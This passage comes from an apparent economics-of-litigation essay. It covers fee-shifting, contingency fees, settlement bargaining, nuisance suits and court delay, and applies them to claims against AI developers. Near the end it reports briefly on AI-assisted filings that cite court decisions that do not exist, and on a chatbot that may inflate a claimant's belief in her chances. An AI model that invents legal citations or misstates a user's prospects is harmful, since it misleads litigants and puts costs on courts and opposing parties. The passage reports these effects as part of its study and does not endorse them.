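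Helland and Yoon applied the same method to settlements. The average settlement under loser-pays was $321,401, while the comparable American-rule figure was at most $268,186. But this result assumes that loser-pays did not affect which claims people dropped. When they relaxed that assumption, they could no longer tell whether settlements had risen.

Loser-pays can also lead to larger settlements without claims being any stronger. A defendant who is likely to lose expects to pay the claimant's costs as well, so he will pay more to settle the same case. If the two sides split the difference in the example above, a claim with an 80 percent chance of winning $100,000 settles for $80,000 under the American rule and $86,000 under loser-pays. The higher win rates are harder to explain this way.

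Helland and Yoon found a surge in lawsuits by patients injured in 1984 during August and September 1985, just before the loser-pays rule ended. The date of injury was supposed to determine which rule applied, but these patients seem to have hoped that filing early would keep them under loser-pays. People with weak cases would have had good reason to wait.

By then the doctors wanted the rule gone too. In 1983 a court had ordered a Florida doctor to pay a patient's lawyers several million dollars, and the state medical association complained that the rule had greatly increased legal spending. Helland and Yoon found no firm evidence that defence costs had risen, but Snyder and Hughes had earlier found a clear increase. These findings don't show whether more or fewer patients sued. In theory the rule could have either effect, and Helland and Yoon don't estimate which it had.

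### A cap on costs in an English court

England has long had a loser-pays rule. In 2010 it weakened the rule in one court, which hears disputes over patents, trademarks and other intellectual property. Winners there could recover no more than £50,000 in costs. Similar cases in the High Court stayed under the old rule, so researchers can use them as a comparison group, which they lacked in Florida.

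A cap encourages large, doubtful claims and discourages small, strong ones, because claimants risk less if they lose but also recover less if they win. Suppose each side spends £100,000. Without the cap, a claim for £400,000 is worth bringing if the chance of winning is above 33 percent, and the cap lowers that threshold to 30 percent. For a claim of £100,000, the cap raises the threshold from 67 to 75 percent.

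Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*, collected data by hand from more than 2,000 case files covering 2007 to 2013. They found that patent filings rose after the reform compared with both other kinds of case in the same court and the High Court. Smaller claimants won less often and settled more often, while larger ones spent less on their cases.

Claimants won more often after Florida made the price of suing depend more on the result, and smaller claimants won less often after the English court made it depend less on the result. Both changes fit the theory, although companies fighting over patents are very different from people injured by a product.

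### Lawyers who are paid only if they win

Most injured Americans depend on finding a lawyer who will take the case for a share of the award. By 2005, 15 states regulated these contingency fees, typically by limiting the lawyer's share to about 33 or 40 percent. Supporters hope such limits will reduce frivolous suits, because they think lawyers working for a share will gamble on any case that might pay.

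Helland and Tabarrok (2003), in *Contingency Fees, Settlement Delay, and Low-Quality Litigation*, found that hourly fees encouraged weak suits and delayed settlement. They found this both when they compared states with different fee rules in 1992 and when they compared malpractice claims in Florida before and after the state limited contingency fees.

The likely reason is that a lawyer on a contingency fee loses money on a bad case, while one who bills by the hour earns the same whether the client wins or loses and so has less reason to turn a bad case down. A limit on the contingency fee makes some cases unprofitable for the lawyers who screen them. In the earlier example, with $10,000 of work and an 80 percent chance of winning, a lawyer who took a third of the award needed an award of at least $37,500 to break even. A lawyer who may take 40 percent needs $31,250. If fees are capped at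 a third, a client whose claim falls between the two sums has to pay by the hour, sue alone or give up.

English lawyers can work for a conditional fee, under which they get nothing if the client loses and their normal fee plus an uplift of up to 100 percent if the client wins. Until April 2013, a losing defendant paid the uplift, along with the premium for any insurance the claimant had bought to cover the defendant's costs if the claim failed. Claimants could therefore sue at almost no risk and had no reason to look for a cheaper lawyer.

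Since the reform, claimants who win have had to pay the uplift, and usually the premium, out of their damages. In return, claimants who lose an ordinary injury case no longer have to pay the defendant's costs in most circumstances. Because these opposing changes took effect on the same day, any later change in the number of injury claims reflects both, and is weak evidence of how claimants respond to a lower price.

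The effect on settlements is also unclear in theory. *Conditional Fees and Litigation* models a switch from hourly to conditional fees and finds that it can reduce what both sides spend if the uplift is large enough. But under a loser-pays rule, the switch can also make them less willing to settle.

### Five thousand DoorDash couriers

Organising claimants can also make claims cheaper, without any change in the law. DoorDash, an American food delivery company, required its couriers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time. A courier who thinks the company owes her a few hundred dollars will rarely do so alone, so such requirements normally protect companies from small claims.

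In 2019, 6,250 couriers filed claims at once with the American Arbitration Association, accusing DoorDash of breaking federal and Californian labour law. The association charged the company an administrative fee for each claim. DoorDash refused to pay the total of nearly $12 million, and the association closed the cases, according to an order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

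The couriers then asked the court to make DoorDash arbitrate. During the dispute, the company began requiring couriers to accept a new agreement before they could sign in for work. That agreement named a different arbitration provider, according to the consumer group Public Citizen. DoorDash also asked the court to wait for the possible settlement of a class action, though it had earlier tried to have that type of case thrown out in favour of individual arbitration.

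In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with 5,010 of the couriers. He left out another 869 because there was no proof they had valid arbitration agreements. Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash Got Its Arbitration Wish, Costing Millions Upfront* (2020) reports that he accused the company of "hypocrisy" and that it owed about $1,900 per claim, or nearly $10 million, to begin arbitration.

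According to Quartz, the couriers had paid more than $1.2 million in filing fees, or about $190 each. DoorDash's fees per claim were about ten times as high. If a courier had an even chance of winning $1,000, the company could expect to lose $500 in awards and $1,900 in fees, before paying its own lawyers.

This gives a company a strong reason to avoid mass claims, but a weaker reason to obey the law. DoorDash argued that many of the couriers had no valid claim, but it would have owed the same $1,900 for each of them. The fee also depends on a contract the company writes, and DoorDash tried to rewrite its contract within weeks. Many AI companies' customers also agree to terms of service, and judges have already sent some AI disputes to private arbitration.

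### Flight compensation in Germany

Under European Union law, a passenger whose flight arrives at least three hours late can claim €250, €400 or €600, depending mainly on the distance. The airline doesn't have to pay if extraordinary circumstances, such as a severe storm, caused the delay. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer by the hour to recover €250.

Online companies such as Flightright, which started in Germany in 2010, have made these claims easy. The passenger enters a flight number, and the company checks the claim against flight and weather data, pursues the airline and keeps a share of the money if it succeeds. A company that took 30 percent of each payout and won 90 percent of its €400 claims would earn €108 per claim on average, so it would need to handle each one for less than that. Software can keep the cost that low because the cases are so alike.

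Claims against airlines have become a large part of the civil work at some German local courts near big airports. Each case is simple, but a judge still has to decide it if the airline won't pay. The courts have also looked to software, and the one in Frankfurt has tested a program that suggests standard passages for its judgments.

Flight delay claims are unusually easy to process in bulk because the law fixes the amount of compensation and the passenger doesn't have to show that the airline was careless. Claims for most injuries from AI would be much harder. If a fault made an AI agent overcharge thousands of customers in the same way, and the law gave them a claim, those claims might be nearly as easy to process.

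### How cheaper drafting differs from a lower fee

The British fees show that the price of suing can strongly affect how many small claims people file. But tribunals were meant for people without lawyers, and the fee was most of what many workers had to pay. In an ordinary injury lawsuit, drafting the complaint is only a small part of the cost, so cheaper drafting should matter less. Cheaper drafting also saves little where people only have to fill in a form, as in California's small claims courts, where Zhang and colleagues found no increase in filings. The British result is probably the best guide to claims where drafting the complaint is the main obstacle.

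Saving claimants drafting time also attracts a somewhat better mix of claims than lowering a court fee does, because a winner can often recover the fee but not the time. Suppose a court abolishes a $400 fee that losing defendants would have refunded. If there are no other costs, this makes suing newly worthwhile for a claimant with an 80 percent chance of winning only if less than $100 is at stake, and for one with a 20 percent chance at any sum below $1,600. If AI instead saves $400 worth of unrefunded drafting time, the limits are $500 and $2,000. The saving still helps weak claims over a wider range of sums, but strong claims gain much more than they would from the lower fee. Where defendants often fail to pay, as in Britain, a refundable fee works more like unrefunded drafting time, and the difference shrinks.

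Unlike a fee cut, AI can also change whether a worker believes she has a case. She may learn by using it that her employer broke the law, or come to believe so wrongly. Her employer can use AI to respond, whereas the British reforms changed what only one side had to pay.

Removing fees and making drafting cheaper both give courts more work. British tribunals lost their fee income just as claims returned, although that income, after waivers, had covered only 13 percent of their costs. When drafting gets cheaper, courts still charge fees, so the extra claims bring in some money. But unless fees cover the full cost of a case, either courts need more public funding or claimants wait longer.

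The strength of new claims may depend heavily on who supplies the AI. A contingency-fee lawyer or a flight-compensation company loses money on a claim that fails, so it has a reason to turn bad claims away. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot by subscription earns the same whether or not the user's lawsuit succeeds. If injured people mostly use AI through firms that take a share of the compensation, the new claims could be stronger than those people draft alone with a chatbot, even if drafting costs the same.

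## How do settlements change, and when is a weak claim worth paying off?

Most injured people who get money from a company get it through a settlement rather than a verdict. What an AI developer pays for an accident therefore depends mainly on what it agrees to out of court. Cheaper litigation changes that amount even if every claim stays as strong as before, because what a company will pay to settle depends partly on the legal costs it saves by settling.

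### The settlement range

As in the earlier examples, a claimant will settle for anything above her expected award minus her legal costs, and the defendant will pay up to the expected award plus its own. With *p* as her chance of winning and *A* as the award, the settlement range runs

*from pA − claimant's cost to pA + defendant's cost*

If the two sides split the difference, they settle for the expected award plus half the amount by which the defendant's litigation costs exceed the claimant's. Gans (2024) uses this formula in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*. But a defendant can always pay the whole claim, so it should never settle for more than that. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985) include this ceiling in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*.

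The first two rows of the table apply the range to one of the faulty AI agent's 1,000 victims. Like the others, she lost $8,000, and AI has cut her cost of suing to $1,000. The last two rows apply the range to someone who also claims $8,000 but has only a 2 percent chance of winning.

| Chance of winning | Claimant's cost | Developer's cost | Least she accepts | Most it pays | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
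| 50% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $8,000 | $5,500 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 2% | $100 | $10,000 | $60 | $8,000 | $4,030 |
| 2% | $100 | $100 | $60 | $260 | $160 |

(Without the ceiling, the developer's limit in the first row would be $14,000 and the midpoint $8,500, which is more than the victim lost. In the third row the midpoint would be $5,110.)

The settlement payment depends on whose costs fall more. If AI makes suing cheap and defence stays expensive, the victim gets $1,500 more than her expected award, and settling with all 1,000 victims would cost the developer $5.5 million. If AI cuts both sides' costs to $1,000, she gets exactly her expected award, and the total would be $4 million. Both totals exceed the $3 million cost of the safety measure.

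The person with a 2 percent chance of winning has an expected award of $160, so she would not pay $1,000 to sue. If suing costs $100, she can expect to gain $60 by suing, and if defence costs $10,000, she can settle for $4,030. She is 25 times less likely to win than the victim with the even chance, but her settlement is almost three quarters as large.

Payments like this reduce the reward for taking care. Suppose that suing costs $100 and that reasonable care would lower each claimant's chance of winning from 50 to 2 percent. If defence costs $10,000, care lowers the midpoint from $5,950 to $4,030, which saves the developer $1,920 per claim. If defence costs $100, care lowers it from $4,000 to $160, which saves twice as much. The saving is smaller when defence is expensive because the developer would pay up to the full $8,000 whether the claim is strong or weak, so care lowers only the claimant's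 limit. But cheap defence reduces the reward for a precaution that prevents the accident altogether, from $5,950 per claim to $4,000.

### Claimants who would never go to trial

In the table, every claimant would go to trial if she had to. Rosenberg and Shavell showed that a company may also pay a claimant who would drop her case before trial. In their example, she has a 1 percent chance of winning $1,000. Filing costs her $25 and going on to trial would cost another $100, so she would not go that far. She files and demands $180. If the company ignores her, she wins the full $1,000 by default. If it defends itself, she drops the case, but only after it has spent $200 on lawyers, so paying her $180 is its cheapest option.

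Filing a hopeless complaint to get a settlement works whenever filing costs less than defending. AI makes the complaint almost free to write, but the claimant still has to pay the $405 federal court fee unless the court waives it. If a company could use AI to get rid of a hopeless complaint for less than $405, nobody who had to pay the fee would gain by filing one.

People with good claims can use the same leverage. Rosenberg and Shavell give the example of a claimant with a 70 percent chance of winning $300 at a trial that would cost her $250. The trial isn't worth it, but she can still get up to $200 from a defendant that would have to spend that much to defend itself. By this logic, even when a full lawsuit cost $10,000, some of the 1,000 victims could have got a settlement by filing a cheap complaint.

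Bebchuk, a Harvard economist and legal scholar, objected in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer* (1987) that in practice the defendant may not have to spend much before the claimant has to spend something too. A motion to dismiss is a fairly cheap way to end a hopeless case, though Rosenberg and Shavell thought that a skilled claimant could usually write a complaint that would survive one. The Supreme Court has since required complaints to be more plausible, in two decisions that *An Alternative to Iqbal* interprets as a response to nuisance suits. Lawyers at Fisher Phillips, which defends employers, say in *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* that AI helps people write complaints that are harder to dismiss, but the dismissal rates in *The New Pro Se* suggest otherwise.

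Rosenberg and Shavell also concluded that nuisance suits would disappear under a loser-pays rule, because a defendant that could recover its legal costs would never pay to avoid them. This protects defendants only if the loser actually pays. *The AI-assisted litigant in person*, by the English law firm Kennedys, describes recovering costs from a self-represented claimant as difficult and rare.

### When the developer can't tell who is bluffing

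Bebchuk's own explanation is that the defendant doesn't know which claimants would go to trial. Suppose an AI developer faces many claims for $8,000. Some claimants are serious. They have a 50 percent chance of winning and would spend $1,000 on a trial, so they will accept $3,000. The others are bluffing and will give up if the developer refuses to pay. A trial against a serious claimant costs the developer $6,000 on average, including $2,000 for its defence.

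Offering every claimant $3,000 saves the developer money if more than half of them are serious. Everyone accepts the offer, whereas without it the developer would spend $6,000 on each serious claimant and nothing on the others.

Lower legal costs on either side make the developer less willing to pay. If AI cuts the developer's defence cost to $500, the developer will make the offer only if more than two thirds of the claimants are serious. If AI instead cuts the claimants' trial costs to $500, the serious ones hold out for $3,500, and the developer will pay that only if more than 58 percent of the claimants are serious. Bebchuk proves that both effects hold more generally, but he assumes the mix of claimants stays the same. AI would probably change that mix, because cheaper trials turn some bluffers into serious claimants and cheaper complaints attract new bluffers.

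According to *Advantage Defendant* (Schwartz and Wickelgren, 2007), a 1990 paper by Katz rests on the same idea. If enough people are willing to bluff, they will keep filing until they make up half of the claimants in the example. The developer then does equally well by paying or refusing, and may pay only some of the time. Bluffing stops being profitable once the chance of an offer multiplied by $3,000 is no more than the cost of filing. This happens when the share of claimants who get an offer falls to 10 percent if filing costs $300, or to 1 percent if it costs $30. Very cheap filing could therefore nearly end early offers, including offers to people with good claims.

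### Spending in stages

In a later article, *A New Theory Concerning the Credibility and Success of Threats to Sue* (1996), Bebchuk argued that a weak threat to sue can become believable because people pay for a lawsuit bit by bit. Schwartz and Wickelgren work through his example, in which a claimant has an expected award of 100 and a lawsuit would cost each side 140. If she had to spend the 140 all at once, she would never sue.

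Now suppose each side spends 70, has a chance to settle, and spends another 70 if they don't. Once the first 70 is gone, the claimant will spend 70 more to gain 100. At that point she will accept as little as 30, and the defendant will pay up to 170. If they split the difference, she gets 100, which makes the first 70 worth spending. The defendant can predict this, so it pays her before either side has spent anything.

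So far AI has mostly cut the early costs of litigation, which matters only if the claimant could afford the trial. If the first stage cost her 110, she would not start, but she would if an AI tool reduced that to 10. If the trial cost her 120, however, she would always give up before it, and the defendant could safely refuse to pay her however little she had spent on drafting.

A claimant's threat to litigate is stronger when she has already paid for the legal work. Rasmusen (1998) gives the example of a company whose lawyer earns a fixed salary and has nothing else to do. A chatbot subscription is similar, since the claimant pays the same fee however many motions she drafts.

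Klement found that spending in stages helps a claimant less when the defendant knows something about its own liability that she does not. If her total costs are high enough, she will not sue, even if she can spread them over many small steps. AI developers usually know more than claimants about their own precautions, so lowering the total cost may help claimants more than letting them spread it out.

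### Why the defendant may not split the difference

Schwartz and Wickelgren think that Bebchuk's 1996 result depends on unrealistic bargaining. He assumed that one side, chosen at random, makes a single final offer. In real negotiations, a defendant can answer every demand with a counter-offer of 30. The claimant would get no more than that by continuing the case, so she can't credibly threaten to continue, and the defendant has no reason to raise its offer. A claimant who expects only 30 won't spend 70 to get it, so her original threat isn't credible either.

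The same argument applies to the $8,000 claims. The developer would settle with each victim for $3,000, the least she would accept, no matter how much its own lawyers cost. All 1,000 settlements would total $3 million, the same as the price of the safety measure. The measure would be clearly worth buying only if the victims' costs fell further.

That conclusion seems too strong. Fisher Phillips describes a self-represented claimant who filed a memorandum of more than 40 pages with hundreds of pages of evidence. The employer settled before its lawyers had to reply, for much more than is usual in such cases. This is only one case, but the cost of replying seems to have affected the settlement amount.

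Schwartz and Wickelgren also argue that spending in stages helps defendants who have weak defences. Suppose a claim is worth 200, and a defence would cost each side 140 and reduce the claim's value to 100. The defendant would not spend 140 at once to save 100. But if the cost comes in two stages of 70, a defendant that has spent the first 70 will spend the second to save 100. The claimant would also have to spend another 70 to win 100, so at that point she would settle for 30. The defendant's threat to spend the first 70 is therefore credible, because doing so cuts the eventual payment from 200 to 30. The claimant would have to spend 70 in the first stage to receive that 30, so she drops the claim.

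Companies can use AI to find and argue such defences. De Mot and Stein explain in *Talking Points* that even unbiased mistakes by judges can then hurt claimants with good cases, because a claimant has to defeat every defence while the company needs only one to succeed. If a judge has a 10 percent chance of wrongly accepting each defence, and the mistakes are independent, a good claim has a 73 percent chance of surviving three defences and a 53 percent chance of surviving six. Both sides would take these odds into account when they settle.

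### Companies that refuse on principle

A company that expects many claims has a reason to fight even when settling a single claim would cost less, because refusing to pay can discourage others. Suppose it could settle the claim with a 2 percent chance of winning for $4,030. Fighting it through to a verdict would cost $10,160 on average, which is $6,130 more. The company still saves money overall if its refusal discourages two similar claims. Vu (2025), a partner at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, gives clients similar advice about AI-assisted disability and housing suits, because paying would encourage more of them.

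A company can also spread the cost of its defence across similar suits. In an example from Rosenberg and Shavell, preparing the common facts for 1,000 nuisance suits costs $20,000, and each suit needs another $50 of work. The defence therefore costs an average of $70 per suit, so a plaintiff who spends more than $70 on filing can't make money from a settlement. This should work well for an AI developer, since one fault in a widely used product would lead to many claims with the same facts.

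Reputation is less reliable as a deterrent. It works only if claimants know that the company refuses to pay, and a person who sues once with a chatbot's help may never find out. Some claimants don't seem to care. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes a man who has been suing two internet companies, ICANN and Verisign, over the rights to single-character website names. He lost, and the court ordered him to pay more than $66,000 in legal fees. He then appealed with a 456-page opening brief. At least two other people have sued Verisign since he threatened that more suits would follow.

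Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants make settlements unenforceable, so that a claimant who was only bluffing would have nothing to gain. In *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, Sichelman objects that this would also stop good claims. The claimant in Rosenberg and Shavell's $300 example, for instance, depends on a settlement because a trial would cost more than she could expect to win.

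### Patent suits and companies with cash

Patent litigation gives some idea of how people who sue for a settlement choose their targets. *Patent Trolls* (Cohen, Gurun and Kominers, 2019) found that companies that own patents but don't make products, often known as patent trolls, tend to sue firms that have plenty of cash, even when the cash comes from a business unrelated to the patent. They also tend to sue firms that are busy with other lawsuits. Firms that settled with them or lost in court later did less research.

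Cash from an unrelated business has no bearing on whether a firm copied an invention, so the pattern suggests that ability to pay matters more to these claimants than the merits. A large AI developer would be an obvious target for similar suits. But patent trolls sue repeatedly as a business and may behave differently from someone who has lost $8,000.

According to Patent Progress (2013), an advocacy site critical of patent trolls, the economist Hovenkamp modelled the price of a weak patent and showed that a licence is worth the cost of litigation plus the expected award. That sum is the top of the settlement range, so even a patent with no chance in court is worth something. Patent Progress has also suggested that firms promise in advance to fight such suits together and share the cost. Otherwise each firm has a reason to settle and wait for another to pay to get the patent struck down.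 AI developers could have the same problem if a weak legal theory threatened all of them.

### More work for the same money

These examples treat legal costs as fixed, but each side chooses how much work to do. Curl and colleagues expect that when both sides have AI, they will use the savings to write more. Economists describe such rivalry with contest models, in which each side's chance of winning depends on how much work it does relative to the other.

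In a simple model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pages written. If $8,000 is at stake and a page costs both sides the same, each does best by spending a quarter of the stake, or $2,000, and the claimant has an even chance of winning. If AI halves the price of a page for both, each side writes twice as many pages but still spends $2,000, so the settlement range stays at $2,000 to $6,000.

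The result is different if AI helps one side more than the other. If a page costs the claimant a quarter of what it costs the developer, she writes four times as many pages and wins 80 percent of the time. Each side spends only $1,280, because neither gains much from extra pages when the odds are so uneven. The settlement range rises to between $5,120 and $7,680, although the facts haven't changed.

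If extra work has less influence on a judge's decision, both sides spend less, but halving the price of that work for both still leaves their spending unchanged. Courts can let the parties keep the savings by limiting the number or length of filings. The model also assumes that both sides know when more work is no longer worth it, which may not always be true. A lawyer interviewed in Law360's *His Client Got A Pro Se Suit. Then The AI Filings Started* received 21 motions, sometimes almost one a day, in an employment case he considered weak.

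### Can AI predict the result?

Two sides that agree about the odds rarely need a trial, so a tool that predicted verdicts could lead to more settlements. Gans models a tool that is always right. A claimant who buys a prediction will show it to the defendant if it is favourable, and if she doesn't, the defendant will conclude that it was unfavourable. Either way, both sides know how the trial would end. A claimant who is certain to lose therefore can't use the threat of a trial to get a nuisance payment.

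Gans finds that neither side buys the prediction if they already agree on the odds, because they can settle first and save its price, but they may buy it if they disagree. In the earlier example, with $100,000 at stake and trial costs of $10,000 a side, suppose the claimant puts her chance of winning at 70 percent and the defendant puts it at 40 percent. They go to trial because their estimates are more than 20 points apart. A prediction would let them settle, and each side would pay up to $10,000 for it.

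Gans assumes that neither side has private information, which is rarely true of a suit against an AI developer. Prediction tools are also trained on past cases, and courts have decided few cases about harm from AI. Existing products do better in areas with many precedents. Gans mentions Blue J Legal, for example, which trained its software on tax law.

A general-purpose chatbot could make cases harder to settle. If it leads a claimant to think her chance of winning is 70 percent when it is really 40 percent, it creates the kind of disagreement that leads to a trial. Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, says there is "not really the option of a nuisance settlement" with some of these claimants because they want hundreds of thousands of dollars. In models of nuisance suits, the claimant asks for slightly less than the cost of defence. If she asks for far more, a company that would rather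 fight will refuse to settle, and both sides will have to pay for litigation.

### Who has the data?

Predicting settlement amounts well requires information about past settlements, which are mostly confidential. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) argues that legal technology will therefore favour companies that repeatedly face the same kind of claim. These companies know what they paid in earlier cases, but an injured person can't look up what other people received for a similar injury.

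His main example is Colossus, a program that most large American car and property insurers have used to value injury claims. The adjuster enters details of the injury, the treatment and the claimant's lawyer, and the program recommends a settlement range. McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped the insurer Allstate introduce Colossus, reported that payments fell by around 20 percent on the claims the program evaluated. Some insurers allegedly lowered the recommendations further by leaving large settlements out of the program's data.

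Claimants' lawyers could have refused the lower offers and gone to trial, but this was rarely worthwhile for them. The median jury award in a car accident case was $17,000 in 2005, which would earn a lawyer on a contingency fee about $5,500. AI might make some of these trials worthwhile by reducing the preparation they require.

The 20 percent fall does not prove that insurers underpaid people. Engstrom accepts that Colossus probably reduced payments for fraudulent claims and made similar claims more likely to receive similar sums. The figure also comes from a consultant reviewing its own project. If the figure is roughly right, insurers would have to pay 25 percent more claims to spend as much in total as before.

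Cheaper document review helps claimants only if judges respond by allowing broader requests. Otherwise the company that holds the documents keeps the savings, and Engstrom expects it to get better settlements because the side with lower costs can hold out for more.

He also describes software that Walmart developed with a law firm and a technology company, LegalMation. It drafts routine documents and predicts how a case will end. A company with such a tool can settle the strong claims quietly and take the weak ones to court, a pattern Engstrom calls the "litigation of losers". Over time, the published decisions and awards come mostly from weak cases. Judges and lawyers use those decisions to value later claims, so settlements of strong claims may fall too.

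His chapter came out only a few months after ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover what happens when almost anyone can draft a complaint cheaply. Cheap drafting has reduced companies' advantage in writing complaints and responses, but not their advantage in information. AI developers don't yet have the decades of claims data that car insurers have, but they will build it up, while the people they injure will not unless courts or legislatures require companies to disclose settlements.

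### What companies say they are paying

No study yet appears to measure how AI has affected the size of settlements. Court records, including those Shah and Levy used, rarely show how much was paid. Most of what we know about defence costs comes from law firms that represent companies, and these firms have an interest in making the problem sound serious.

White told Strom that a case against a self-represented claimant can cost 10 to 15 percent more to defend than a typical employment claim. For a defence that used to cost $100,000, the increase would raise the midpoint of the settlement range by $5,000 to $7,500, whether or not the claim was any good. Vu, who handles disability cases, told Strom that hers cost far more than usual and that some claimants reply to a filing within an hour. Baker Donelson, another law firm, tells employers that cheap cases against people without lawyers are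 becoming the exception.

Part of the extra expense comes from checking whether the court decisions cited in a filing exist. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that a defendant has to do this even when the claim has no merit. In the case about website names, the defence lawyers asked for more than $210,000 for checking invented citations and answering what the judge called bad-faith litigation. The court awarded $66,000, less than a third of that.

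The insurer Nippon had the largest legal bill in these reports. According to Product Law Perspective (2026), it had settled a case with a woman who then used ChatGPT to try to reopen it. After a judge refused, she made more than 60 filings, and Nippon spent nearly $300,000 responding. Nippon is now suing OpenAI, arguing that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. These are Nippon's allegations, and the case is too extreme to be much of a guide to ordinary claims. But despite the expense, Nippon did not pay her to settle again.

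Other evidence suggests that expensive defence doesn't automatically lead to payments. New England Biz Law Update's *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (2026) describes data on federal employment cases from Lex Machina, a legal analytics company. Cases with self-represented plaintiffs settle much less often than others, partly because the plaintiffs expect too much money. When courts decide these cases on the merits, the plaintiffs lose more than 40 for each one they win, about the same ratio as in the previous five years.

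Fisher Phillips tells employers that the nuisance value of these suits has risen, but also that they should be prepared to take them to trial. Both can be true because higher defence costs raise the most a company would pay to settle, while a claimant who expects a huge award may refuse even that amount. Insurers' records of closed claims, like the Florida records Helland and Yoon used, could show which effect is larger.

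## Do weak claims crowd out strong ones?

Weak claims can harm people with strong ones, who may wait longer for a judge or get less of the judge's time and patience. Courts and legislatures may also respond with rules that block strong claims along with weak ones. Many judges now complain about AI-assisted filings, but there is little measured evidence so far that these filings have slowed other people's cases. There is better evidence that rules can block strong claims, though most of it predates AI.

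### Delay as a price

When a court gets more cases than it can handle, the wait gets longer. George Priest, one of the two economists behind the model of which cases go to trial, argued in 1989 that the wait itself then limits demand. A long wait leads some people to settle, give up or never file, and more people pursue their cases when it shortens. Filings and delay therefore reach a balance, and hiring more judges shortens the wait by less than one would expect.

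Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and people file 900, so everyone gets a prompt decision. Then AI makes complaints cheaper to prepare, and filings rise to 1,400. Assume the original 900 claims are strong and the 500 new ones are weak. If nobody reacts to the delay, the backlog grows by 400 cases a year, adding about five months to the wait each year.

In Priest's account, people respond to longer waits by settling or dropping out. If each year of waiting leads 100 of the 1,400 to do so, the wait stops growing at four years, because only 1,000 cases a year then need a decision. If strong and weak claimants leave at the same rate, the court decides 643 strong claims a year instead of 900.

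Now suppose the government hires enough judges to decide 1,200 cases a year. If people kept filing 1,000 cases a year, the court would eventually clear its backlog. But as the wait gets shorter, some of the people it had deterred start to file, and the wait stops falling at two years.

*The duration of personal injury litigation* (2000) tested this idea on a programme meant to reduce court delay. The strongest form of the theory predicts that new demand will cancel out the whole improvement. That did not happen in the period studied. Settlements and verdicts both came sooner, and there was no evidence that a larger share of cases went to trial.

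### What a four-year wait does to a strong claim

A claimant with an 80 percent chance of winning $50,000 has a claim worth $40,000, leaving legal costs aside, if a court decides it today. Suppose instead that the decision is four years away, and she is living on a credit card that charges 20 percent interest, while the company she is suing can borrow at 5 percent. The claim is now worth about $19,300 to her, and the company's expected liability is worth about $32,900. If they split the difference, she settles for $26,100, roughly a third less than the original $40,000, although the facts and the law are the same.

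Courts can offset part of this loss by adding interest to awards, but the rate is rarely as high as a credit card's. Waiting can also weaken the case, because witnesses forget and documents disappear. That usually hurts the claimant more than the defendant, since she has to prove what happened.

Delay, like the British tribunal fees, tends to drive out small claims before weak ones. If suing costs $1,000 up front, a claimant who borrows at 20 percent a year will not bring a strong claim for $5,000 if the wait exceeds 7.6 years. She would still bring a claim with a 10 percent chance of winning $50,000 if the wait were anything under 8.8 years.

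All this assumes that a weak claim takes as much of a judge's time as a strong one. If the judge can deal with a weak claim in a fifth of the time, the 500 new claims fill only the 100 places the court had to spare, and no queue forms. The damage therefore depends less on how many weak claims arrive than on how quickly someone can recognise them. Long AI-written filings add to the damage by making weak claims harder to recognise quickly.

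### What judges have said, and what anyone has measured

In October 2026 Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in a civil case in which one party had used AI to prepare his submissions. Mach (2026), in *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, reports that she described a growing number of long, aggressive and incomprehensible filings, some of which she suspected AI had produced. Concerned for the other people who need a judge, she warned that judges will not always have time to explain why an AI-generated argument is baseless.

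In September, Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal warned that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings", in an opinion criticising a family lawyer for "AI slop" (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). One American judge has called AI-assisted suits by people without lawyers "an existential threat to the federal courts", according to GigaLaw's *AI-Generated Legal Filings Creating Burdens for Court System*.

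These reports deserve some weight because they come from people who see the filings every day. But an overworked judge can't easily tell how much of the extra work comes from AI. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, told Mach that the province has too few judges to hear all the applications it receives and that AI is only one possible cause of delay.

Colorado's federal court shows how hard it is to separate AI's effect on filings from other causes. Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports a talk by Scott Varholak, the court's chief magistrate judge. He expects civil filings to reach 7,000 this year, double the usual 3,500, and his own docket has grown from 252 cases when he started in 2016 to 534. He attributes the increase to AI-assisted filings and to immigration detainees, who file about 100 petitions a week. At that pace, 35 weeks of petitions would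 account for the whole increase in filings. AI may have more effect on his own workload, because district judges pass motions from self-represented litigants to magistrate judges, and he says these motions have become longer and more frequent.

In the best measurement so far, Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases generate more docket entries than before AI, but about the same share end within 180 days. Judges and clerks therefore seem to have handled the extra work without falling behind, at least at the time of the study. Filings have kept rising since, and a 180-day measure would miss delays in longer cases, which include most serious injury claims.

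### Less attention and more suspicion

Even if cases end as quickly as before, judges may be spending less time on each one. They may also start to expect complaints to be weak. Suppose a judge's first impression is right 80 percent of the time, whether the complaint is strong or weak. When half of all complaints are strong, one that looks strong is strong 80 percent of the time. When only a tenth are strong, the figure drops to 31 percent. That gives a hurried judge a reason to doubt a complaint that would once have seemed convincing.

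Judges are supposed to decide each case on its own merits, and there is little sign yet that they have become harsher. Dismissals of self-represented cases rose only slightly in Shah and Levy's data, and weaker claims could explain the increase. Self-represented plaintiffs were already losing 96 percent of the time from 1998 to 2017, before chatbots, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

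Suspicion does the most harm when judges treat signs of AI as signs of a bad case. The family lawyer whom the Florida court criticised denied using AI for any court filings. In *Shiloh Friend v. Carlos Serpa, Jr* (2025), the same court found that a party without a lawyer had cited several cases that did not exist, but it still upheld the earlier ruling in his favour on the merits.

### Sanctions, bans and disclosure

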